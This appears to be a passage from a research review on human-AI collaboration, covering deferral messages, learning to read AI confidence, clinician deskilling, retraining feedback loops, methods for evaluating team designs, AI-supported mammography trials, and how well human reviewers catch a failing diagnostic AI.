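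| People weigh the AI's confidence against their own | Answers move towards the AI's when it seems surer than they are | Confidence ratings before and after the AI's answer appears |
| People take a deferral as reassurance | c rises and d′ stays the same | People's guesses at the answer the AI withheld |
| Visible scores draw attention from the other conditions | c rises only when other scores are visible | Eye movements across the patient's record, with some or all scores withheld |
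| People gain confidence from being chosen | Confidence rises and people follow advice less | Confidence ratings after the notice but before the case appears |
| Targets become rarer or more common | c changes and d′ stays the same | Error rates on the same cases in different mixes, with no message |

A slow answer may reflect hesitation rather than a more thorough search, so eye tracking is more informative than response time alone. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* used eye tracking and secretly added a target to a display after either two or four seconds. When targets appeared sooner, people gave up sooner on displays without one and inspected fewer items before answering "no", which together indicate a shorter search.

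People can also miss fewer targets without searching for longer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed extra displays containing known targets into a search task and told people afterwards whether they had been right. Misses fell, but eye tracking showed that people inspected no more items than before, and their criterion hadn't changed. They had become more likely to look at items resembling the targets in the extra displays. A deferral notice might also change where people look, and measuring search time would not detect that change.

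People sometimes see a target but still miss it because they answer too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct a hasty answer. Patterson and Kunar therefore had participants confirm every response. A study of deferral messages could do the same and record both the first and confirmed answers, to show whether a message changes what people see or only how quickly they press "no".

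## Does behaviour keep changing as people gain experience with an AI?

Behaviour keeps changing, at least within the first hour. People who find out after each case whether the AI was right get much better at interpreting its confidence within fifty tries. Much less is known about changes over months, because nearly all the experiments described so far lasted a single session. For example, the notice "AI model deferred" was still fairly new to Bondi and colleagues' participants when they finished their 80 pictures.

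After a hundred days of using an AI, a person may have learned how far to trust it. They may also be tired, though rest can undo that, and they may have lost some of the skill they need when the AI doesn't help. The AI may have changed too, if its developers retrained it on decisions that the earlier version influenced. These changes can have opposite effects on accuracy. For example, experience might remove the harm that a confusing message does at first, while fading skill lowers accuracy whichever message people see.

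### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI that misstates its confidence. Each of 200 online participants watched 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants saw the correct answer after every judgement.

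The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. The typical confidence levels below are calculated from the published settings, and all figures are percentages.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73 | 27 | 62 | 86 |
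| Overconfident | 88 | 50 | 55 | 87 |
| Underconfident | 50 | 12 | 62 | 88 |
| Reversed | 27 | 73 | 42 | 69 |

To describe this learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence, p, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

ln[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here b is general trust in the AI, and w is how much the person weighs differences in its confidence. After each verdict, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to the person's surprise. With the overconfident AI, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. People therefore started out believing that this AI had about a 65% chance of being right when it stated 50% confidence, and by the end they believed the chance was about 13%. Their scepticism was justified, because the published settings imply that the AI was almost never right when it stated 50% confidence.

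Participants had more difficulty with the reversed AI. In that group, 44% did not get above 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in the other groups. Their average w ended near zero, so they seem to have stopped using the AI's confidence without discovering that they should interpret it in reverse.

So a poorly calibrated display may do less damage after an hour than in the first few minutes, provided that its errors are consistent and in an intuitive direction. But learning was unusually easy in the experiment, because participants got immediate feedback every time and had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Jabbour and colleagues found only weak evidence that earlier experience with AI helps clinicians to interpret a deferral.

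### Beliefs carry over from one task to the next

People also bring expectations from other tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with one simulated AI on three tasks in random order. The AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task. On each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the right answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

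If someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Some of this link could come from people who are optimistic about AI whatever they see. However, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left out people's final estimates. Since the order of tasks was random, this suggests that people's experience on one task did affect their estimates on the next.

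The researchers treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. If an assistant keeps getting grammar wrong, its user has some reason to doubt its travel plans, because both come from the same system. Whether a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely an AI's abilities on different tasks are related, and the experiment fixed those abilities in advance.

Within each task, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. This benchmark was based partly on what participants had said beforehand about how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds. Suppose someone's answers imply a belief of 60% that carries as much weight as nine earlier observations. One error should lower the estimate by 60/10 = 6 points, to 54%. At the average rate in the study, it would fall by about 3 points.

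Higher estimates of the AI's accuracy led people to let it answer more often. The effect of a new tool's messages may therefore depend on what its users last did with a different tool or an older version of the same one. An experiment with newly recruited participants wouldn't show this.

### Does unaided skill decline?

The best-known evidence that using an AI can weaken unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible polyps in late 2021, then had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. The same 19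 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined without the AI. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

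With the AI on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the later period. Comparing AI-on days with AI-off days in those months would put the AI ahead by about 3 points, although both rates were lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such tools for this reason. Retrospective simulations face a related problem, because if using an AI changes how people work without it, unaided answers collected after its introduction may differ from those collected before.

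The study can't show that the AI caused the drop, because the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 earlier. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time on each patient, but the researchers had no data on examination times. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good spell. The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the fall, so the result depends heavily on a few people. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same in both periods, though they were too rare for a precise comparison.

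Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without the AI, because they had got used to its prompts. They had 28 years of experience on average, and three months of part-time AI use seems a short time to forget how to spot a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists became less motivated and less focused.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. They want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice without it. In reply to this and other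 letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

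| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on, but after it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. A moderate loss is still possible. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced group did their last-phase colonoscopies on average about a year and a half after their first-phase ones, so ordinary training could have hidden a loss.

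Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. A temporary drop in attention would explain both results, as would a chance finding in Poland. The two studies also used different AI systems and measured different outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

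### When an AI learns from decisions it has influenced

Suppose a hospital trains an AI on its doctors' diagnoses, gives the AI to the doctors, and later trains a new version on the diagnoses they made with its help. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, set out what this cycle does to quality over time. (ML stands for machine learning.)

Let u be the quality of the current AI, where 1 is the best possible. The characteristic function, Δ(u), gives the average quality of the decisions that people make with that AI's help. If the next AI reproduces those decisions perfectly, its quality is

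next u = Δ(u).

Quality stops changing at a stable point, where Δ(u) = u. Take an invented example:

Δ(u) = 0.92 + 0.5 × (u − 0.92)

An AI that starts at a quality of 0.70 leads to decisions of quality 0.81, and the next AI has the same quality as those decisions. Later versions reach 0.865, 0.893 and 0.906, halving the distance to 0.92 each time. An AI that starts at 0.98 falls to 0.95 and then 0.935, because people overrule some of its good advice and the next version learns their mistakes.

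The starting point matters more if people's decisions are very sensitive to the AI's quality. With another invented function, Δ(u) = 0.80 + 1.5 × (u − 0.80), an AI that starts at 0.82 improves to 0.83 and then 0.845, while one that starts at 0.78 declines to 0.77 and then 0.755. Under the fixed-behaviour assumption, Δ would always equal the quality of people's unaided decisions, so the second version of the AI and every later one would have that quality.

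A hospital with no independent record of the right diagnoses would have trouble telling improvement from decline, because it could only check whether each new AI agrees with the doctors. At a stable point the AI and the doctors agree completely, whether the diagnoses are good or bad.

Sühr and colleagues estimated a real characteristic function using knapsack problems, which have a known best answer. People choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers analysed 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study. Each person had ten problems with 18 items, and three minutes for each one. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six AIs, whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the maximum value.

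People reached 90.9% of the maximum without an AI, 89.4% with the weakest AI and 92.6% with the best. They improved greatly on the weakest AI's suggestions, but they improved on the best AI's by only about half a point, which could be due to chance. The researchers therefore estimated that the stable point is near 92%. The curve is much flatter than in the invented example. Based on these figures, one round of retraining would raise the weakest AI from 72% to about 89%.

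People would have done better still if they had always submitted the more valuable of the two solutions. The screen showed both values, but some participants submitted a solution worth less than the AI's.

Paying a bonus made no detectable difference to scores. Participants earned no bonus, or 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%, and the average score in all four groups was between 88.6% and 90.0%. But the researchers varied the bonus only among people working without an AI, so the experiment can't show whether money changes how people use an AI's suggestions.

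The experiment never ran the retraining cycle. All six AIs learned from perfect solutions, and different people used each one in a single session. The 92% figure is also the quality of the best AI tested, so the experiment couldn't show what people do with a better one. When the researchers counted only perfect solutions, people improved on all six AIs, and no stable point appeared in the range tested. The estimate also doesn't account for experience. If users learn when to overrule the AI, or lose the skill to do so, the curve will shift from one version of the AI to the next.

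### Deferral that follows a person's recent record

A deferral rule can adapt to some of these changes if it tracks how well the person is doing. Mou and colleagues built such a rule by changing one term in Mozannar and Sontag's rule, so that the person's chance of being right, P_t(M_t = Y | X = x), depends on the time t. A neural network estimates this chance from the case, the usual pattern of the person's accuracy over a session, and whether their recent answers on deferred cases were correct.

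In simulations based on the accuracy of three real picture labellers, the system was more accurate with this method than with a rule that ignores time: 93.7% against 90.4% for the first labeller, 93.7% against 91.5% for the second, and 94.8% against 93.9% for the third. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the labellers' actual answers, though the third labeller's gain could have been due to chance. The method also did better with a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and recovered less towards the end of the week, but the researchers had exaggerated this decline to make differences between the methods easier to see.

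Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern in advance. Withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. However, the system receives results only for cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to someone who is tired, it can't detect that they have recovered.

The method can represent change over time but not change caused by a message. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a person's accuracy drops from 82% to 78%, below the AI's 80%, when the screen announces a deferral. After enough deferred cases, the method might detect the lower accuracy and leave such cases to the AI. It couldn't detect that the same person would get 85% with a different notice, or with none, because the message isn't among its inputs. Choosing between messages would require estimating P_t(M_t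 = Y | X = x, s), where s is what the screen shows, from the results of people who worked with more than one message.

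## How can a team be evaluated when people respond to its design?

To evaluate a team when people respond to its design, researchers need to collect new answers from people who see what that design would show them. Researchers can randomise the message on the screen and compare how accurate people are with each version. They can estimate a response function, the curve that links human accuracy to what the AI discloses, and use it to calculate how untried designs would perform. They can also randomise the whole workflow of a real service, such as breast screening.

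These methods differ greatly in cost, and each replaces the assumption that people's behaviour is fixed with a different assumption. The costs below come from the camera-trap experiment by Bondi and colleagues, a fact-checking study described in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), and a trial covered in CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

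| Method | Example of the cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective simulation | Almost nothing, once the old answers exist | People judge a case the same way with an AI as without one |
| Randomised experiment on messages | 198 people at £7 each, for four messages | Real users would respond as the participants did |
| Estimated response function | 1,501 people, 45,030 judgements and over $11,000 in bonuses, for any number of designs | Accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI discloses |
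| Randomised trial in the real workflow | £10 million over three years, for nearly 700,000 women | The AI, the staff and the mix of cases stay as they were in the trial |

### How many judgements does a message experiment need?

A message experiment is cheap, but it needs a lot of judgements. Suppose people's accuracy is p₁ with one message and p₂ with another. The number of independent judgements needed for each message is

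n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For the camera-trap scores of 58.4% and 61.9%, n is about 3,100 judgements per message. The 198 participants each judged 20 pictures with each message, which makes 3,960 judgements per message, so the study was large enough if every judgement was independent. Detecting a gain half as large would have taken about 12,300 judgements per message.

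Answers from the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each message has its own group of people, and each person gives m answers, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With a correlation of 0.05 and 20 pictures each, the factor is 1.95, so the experiment needs about 6,000 judgements from 300 people for each message. Asking each person to judge 80 pictures would reduce the number of people only to about 190, and the number of judgements would rise to about 15,000.

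If everyone sees every message, as in the camera-trap study, a person's general skill affects all the messages equally and doesn't distort the comparison. The study needs fewer participants, but one message can then affect how people read the next. Agarwal and colleagues could check for this because their participants worked with one design for eight statements in a row before moving on to another, with the designs in random order. They repeated the analysis with only the first block, before anyone had seen a second design, and got similar results. Bondi and colleagues couldn't run this check because they mixed their messages from picture to picture.

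The result also depends on which pictures appear with each message. If Bondi and colleagues drew their four random allocations independently, nearly a third of the pictures (0.75⁴ = 0.32) would never have appeared with a given message, so differences in difficulty between pictures would only partly cancel out. Suppose the share of people who get a picture right varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The allocation alone would then give the difference between two messages a standard error of about 3 points, almost as large as the 3.5-point gain. The gain may therefore be less certain than the published test statistic implies. Showing every picture equally often with every message would remove this noise without adding participants.

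Testing people only on deferred cases still takes far fewer pictures than measuring the whole team's accuracy. With 1% of pictures deferred, a trial that compared only total accuracy would need about 3.2 million pictures for each message to detect the 3.5-point gain.

### From a response function to the best design

A message experiment compares only the messages that the researchers thought of including. Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the radiology study described earlier, wanted to predict how designs would perform without testing each one. The August 2026 version of their paper describes a way to do this for yes-or-no questions.

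1. Calibrate the AI's probabilities, so that they match how often statements are true.
2. Show people the AI's probability, x, for many cases and record how often they are right. This gives the response function, V(x).
3. For each x, compare V(x) with max(x, 1 − x), which is the AI's accuracy if it decides alone. An AI that puts the probability at 80% will answer "true" and be right 80% of the time. At 20%, it will answer "false" and also be right 80% of the time.
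4. Automate the cases where max(x, 1 − x) is higher, and pass the rest to people.
5. Decide how much to tell people about those cases. The AI can give its exact probability, or it can group several cases together and give their average.
6. Average the accuracy over all cases, according to how often the AI gives each probability.

The fifth step depends on the shape of V(x). If the curve is convex, bending upwards like a bowl, people do at least as well on average with exact probabilities as with grouped ones. If it bends the other way in places, for example because people stop trying when the AI seems sure, hiding some detail could be better.

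The researchers estimated the curve with a fact-checking task. Participants read statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true, and saw the AI model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. They could search the web before giving their own probability, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as an answer of "true". Participants earned 35 cents for each right answer and saw the correct answer after every statement.

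In July 2024, 1,501 people made 45,030 judgements and were right 73.5% of the time. Always copying the AI would have given 73.3%, but the relative accuracy of people and the AI varied widely with the probability the AI gave. When it gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than the AI alone. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, the AI alone was more accurate. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave 50%.

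This drop in effort didn't make exact probabilities harmful, because the curve was approximately convex. People did worse than automation at the extremes mainly because they trusted their own conclusions too much. Of the statements participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's figure properly would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier study had the opposite problem, so a response function from one group of users may not apply to another.

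### Did the predictions hold for new people?

Agarwal and colleagues then tested five designs on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements with every design. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Design | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides below 33% and above 69%; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| AI decides below 40% and above 67%; people decide the rest and learn only that 57% of these are true | 74.8 | 74.7 |
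| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| People decide everything and see one of three averages (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2 | 72.5 |
| People decide everything and learn only that 65% of statements are true | 67.3 | 68.9 |

Every prediction came within 1.6 points of the result, and the predicted ranking of the designs was broadly right. Automating the statements the AI was confident about helped. Keeping people for the uncertain statements also helped, since the best design beat full automation by 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's probability on those uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

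An error of 1.6 points is less impressive when the five designs differ by only six points. According to the response function, seeing the AI's probability should have raised people's accuracy by 6.2 points when they decided every statement, but it rose by only 3.5. In the two designs with automation, errors could come only from the people's part of the score, because the researchers calculated the AI's part from its calibrated probabilities. People decided about 45% of statements in the best design, so a 2-point error in predicting their accuracy would change the total by only 0.9 points.

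A more demanding test is to predict people's accuracy for each of the three averages in the fourth design. The table compares predictions based on the response function with predictions that make the fixed-behaviour assumption and use answers from people who hadn't seen the AI's probability for the individual statement.

| Average shown | Predicted from the response function | Predicted from answers without the AI's probability | Observed |
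|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73 | 61 | 73 |
| 57% | 64 | 64 | about 64 |
| 81% | 79 | 74 | 78 |

The fixed-behaviour assumption failed badly where the AI gave people useful information. But it did as well as the response function on the uncertain statements, the ones a deferral system would pass to people. Retrospective simulation would therefore have worked for a system that deferred on these statements and told people little about them.

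The two methods' predictions differ more for a design that automates only "true" answers. Suppose the AI decides every statement with a probability above 58%, and people judge the rest without seeing individual probabilities. Retrospective simulation predicts that people will be right on 61.2% of the statements they judge. The response function predicts 65.3%, because it accounts for people adjusting to a set with fewer true statements. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this design, so we don't know which prediction is closer.

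Researchers can also use the response function to predict when a display would stop working. Vodrahalli and colleagues raised people's accuracy by exaggerating an AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a similar exaggeration in fact-checking would result in 74.7% accuracy if people took the figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated figures.

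### When more than the probability matters

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message conveys. So two messages that both imply a 50% chance must lead to the same accuracy, even if their wording differs. People's effort can vary, as long as it also depends only on that probability.

The camera-trap result appears to break this assumption. Half the pictures contained an animal, and the notice "AI model deferred" doesn't make either answer more likely. The probability that a picture contains an animal should therefore be about 50% with or without the notice, and V(0.5) can have only one value. Yet people were 3.5 points more accurate with the notice.

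The wording might have made people look more carefully, but the notice also let them know that the AI was unsure about this picture, which an average doesn't show. Without the notice, people couldn't rule out that the AI was almost certain there was an animal, or almost certain there wasn't. The average can be 50% with or without the notice. Agarwal and colleagues discuss a weaker assumption that allows accuracy to depend on all the probabilities the AI might have given, not just their average. Their best design could still be the best under that assumption, but V(x) alone would no longer be enough to predict how well people do with a vague message.

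The camera-trap messages also gave no probabilities, so some people may have taken the notice as a hint that an animal was hidden in the picture. If so, their estimate of that probability did change. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution about the method but does not clearly refute it.

The fact-checking study also found a small violation. People who knew only that 65% of statements were true did 1.6 points better than predicted. The prediction came from statements that the AI rated at about 65%, which tend to be hard for people too. The full set also included statements that were easy for both. As an extreme example, if a person's own probabilities always matched the AI's, the person would be guessing on every statement the AI rated at 50%. But if the AI had correctly rated half of a set of statements at 0% and the other half at 100%, the person would get every one right without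 seeing those ratings, although their average was also 50%.

The study couldn't test whether wording matters, because every message was a percentage. The design with three averages, which the researchers compare to a traffic light, also showed numbers instead of colours. A direct test would show each group one of three messages, "57%", "the AI is unsure" or "the AI deferred", for the same statements, after explaining that all three meant the same thing. By the earlier formula, detecting a 3.5-point difference near 64% accuracy would take about 3,000 independent judgements for each wording.

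### What changes when the AI improves?

If V(x) describes people and doesn't depend on which AI they use, a designer can replace the AI without recruiting anyone new. Only the sixth step changes, because a better AI gives probabilities near 0% or 100% more often.

Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using a random sample of 5,000 statements. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best collaborative design would still pass 13.9% of statements to people, but would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. By the same calculation, the best design with GPT-4o would pass 45.5% of statements to people and gain 2.3 points. On most of the statements that would still go to people, they are barely more accurate than the new model.

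The same calculation predicts that accuracy on this task would fall by about 3.4 points, to 83.0%, if people saw the new model's probability but made every decision themselves.

These figures are predictions, and nobody in the study worked with the newer model. They are based on people's accuracy in 2024 at each disclosed probability, but the statements to which a stronger model assigns 50% may be harder than those to which GPT-4o assigned 50%. If so, people would add even less than predicted. Problems with the official answers also limit how precisely anyone can measure the remaining errors. The researchers checked 20 statements on which the newer model disagreed with the official answer and found that 12 of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous.

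### Choosing the presentation as well

In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that only the probability matters. By "impressionable", they mean that people's answers depend on how the AI's output is presented. For each case, their framework determines whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. For example, a hospital might show a doctor a warning instead of a diagnosis, then average the doctor's probability with the AI's.

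The framework first learns, from records of past decisions, what tends to happen when a given kind of case gets a given treatment. It then picks the treatment with the lowest expected

error + c × (1 if it asks a person, 0 if not)

where c is the cost of asking. If error is the share of wrong answers and c is 0.1, asking a person is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the cost changes, perhaps because specialists are busy, the system recalculates its choices without any retraining.

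The model starts by treating every outcome as equally likely. An auditing program then uses recorded decisions to look for policies whose real average loss differs enough from the model's prediction. It adjusts the model each time it finds one and stops when none remain. The model only has to predict the policies' average loss well, not each person's answer.

This flexibility requires data in which every combination of deferral, presentation and combining rule had some chance of being used for every kind of case. If a bank has always shown its analysts the same screen, its records can't show how they would respond to a different one. Records of the easy purchases that analysts never see don't help either.

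Rare treatments require much more data. Let γ be the smallest chance that any treatment had of being used. Gao and colleagues prove that each audit needs no more than a number of records that grows with 1/γ², while the minimum for learning a good policy grows with 1/γ. If the rarest treatment had a 1% chance instead of 10%, the proven minimum would be ten times larger, and the number guaranteed to be enough would be a hundred times larger. An organisation using this method would therefore have to randomise its screens deliberately for a while, much as in a message experiment.

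Gao and colleagues tested the framework on three existing datasets. For dating paintings and spotting sarcasm, they used simulated people fitted to the records of Vodrahalli and colleagues. When asking carried no penalty, a neural-network version reached 80.6% accuracy on sarcasm, against 79.2% for the best single policy applied to every case. On paintings, it did no better than the AI alone.

The chest X-ray test used real assessments by 159 radiologists. For each case, the system chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. The score for each diagnosis was one minus the distance between the stated probability and the truth. When there was no penalty for using a radiologist, choosing case by case raised the average score by 0.025 over the best single option. When the penalty was 0.10 or more, the system always used the AI alone. The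 test set had only 65 X-rays, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In the house-price test, simulated people revised their estimates after seeing different kinds of AI assistance. The system cut the average error from 13.4% to 10.5% of the sale price, but it prompted them to revise in fewer than 3% of cases. Without these prompts, the error was 10.6%. Nearly all the improvement came from choosing among a person's first estimate and two AI predictions, so this test shows little about the value of presenting advice well.

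None of the three tests gave the finished system to new people, which Agarwal and colleagues did with their designs. The framework assumes that people keep responding to each presentation as they did in the records. If people get tired or learn to ignore a warning, the framework will need new data.

### Testing the whole workflow

A randomised trial in a real service measures the results of whatever people do, so it doesn't need a model of human behaviour. The largest completed example in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

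Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists read every examination in the standard group. In the AI group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

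The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found by screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
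| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as the trial was designed to do, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, meaning no change. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

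Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers rather than having fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply about 339 cancers found with AI and 265 without it, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if the number of interval cancers hadn't changed, sensitivity would have risen by nearly five of the 6.7 points. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms for years, or ever. However, the panel notes that most were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit.

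The trial supports using the whole package, but it doesn't show why it worked. The AI changed how many radiologists read each examination, which examinations they read together, and what they saw on the screen. Any of these changes could have made radiologists look more or less carefully. A hospital that used the same software with a different threshold or display couldn't be sure of getting the same result.

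Rare outcomes make such trials slow as well as large. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The final results appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the trial began.

By then, the software had changed. MASAI used version 1.7, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under the MASAI rule, more of these cancers would now go to two radiologists. This could improve the results, but it would also change the mix of examinations that radiologists read alone.

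A trial in a real service could also test messages by randomly varying which ones radiologists see. At MASAI's cancer rates, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75% would take roughly 137,000 women for each wording, enough to include about 1,090 with cancer. Comparing two wordings would take about 274,000 women, and more if results varied greatly between radiologists. The English trial, which began in November 2026, is due to include nearly 700,000.

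## Can a human in the loop still serve as a safeguard?

A human reviewer still catches some of an AI's errors, but often fewer than the same person's unaided accuracy would suggest. Many safety plans don't account for this gap. They treat a competent reviewer as enough protection, on the assumption that someone who can judge a case alone will notice when an AI gets it wrong. This is the fixed-behaviour assumption again, applied to safety instead of average accuracy. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a similar expectation about experts who use an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps of a task by itself. The expectation is that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

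Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested these expectations. In one, doctors worked with an AI that gave more and more wrong answers. In the other, data analysts worked with an agent whose opinions depended on a coin flip.

### Doctors reviewing an AI that was failing

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors and 11 were experienced doctors.

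The participants read that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in earlier tests, but the researchers had chosen its answers. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

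Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Half of them had to answer each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these unaided first answers didn't change significantly over the experiment. So these participants could still classify the sounds about as well as before, but they gave up correct answers after the AI disagreed.

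The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings. There were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they contradicted it, which they did 58% of the time. Their review therefore prevented more than half of the errors that would have occurred without a reviewer, but people who had never seen the AI's answers would have made even fewer errors.

Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 did.

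A real malfunction might be slower, or come and go. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall in accuracy. The mismatched pictures probably don't explain the fall, because people judged the same mismatched recordings unaided without a significant drop. But only 24 people gave unaided answers, so a modest drop could have gone undetected.

### Why judging first did not help

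Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations of the AI's recommendations. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, people tended to perform better with the systems they liked less.

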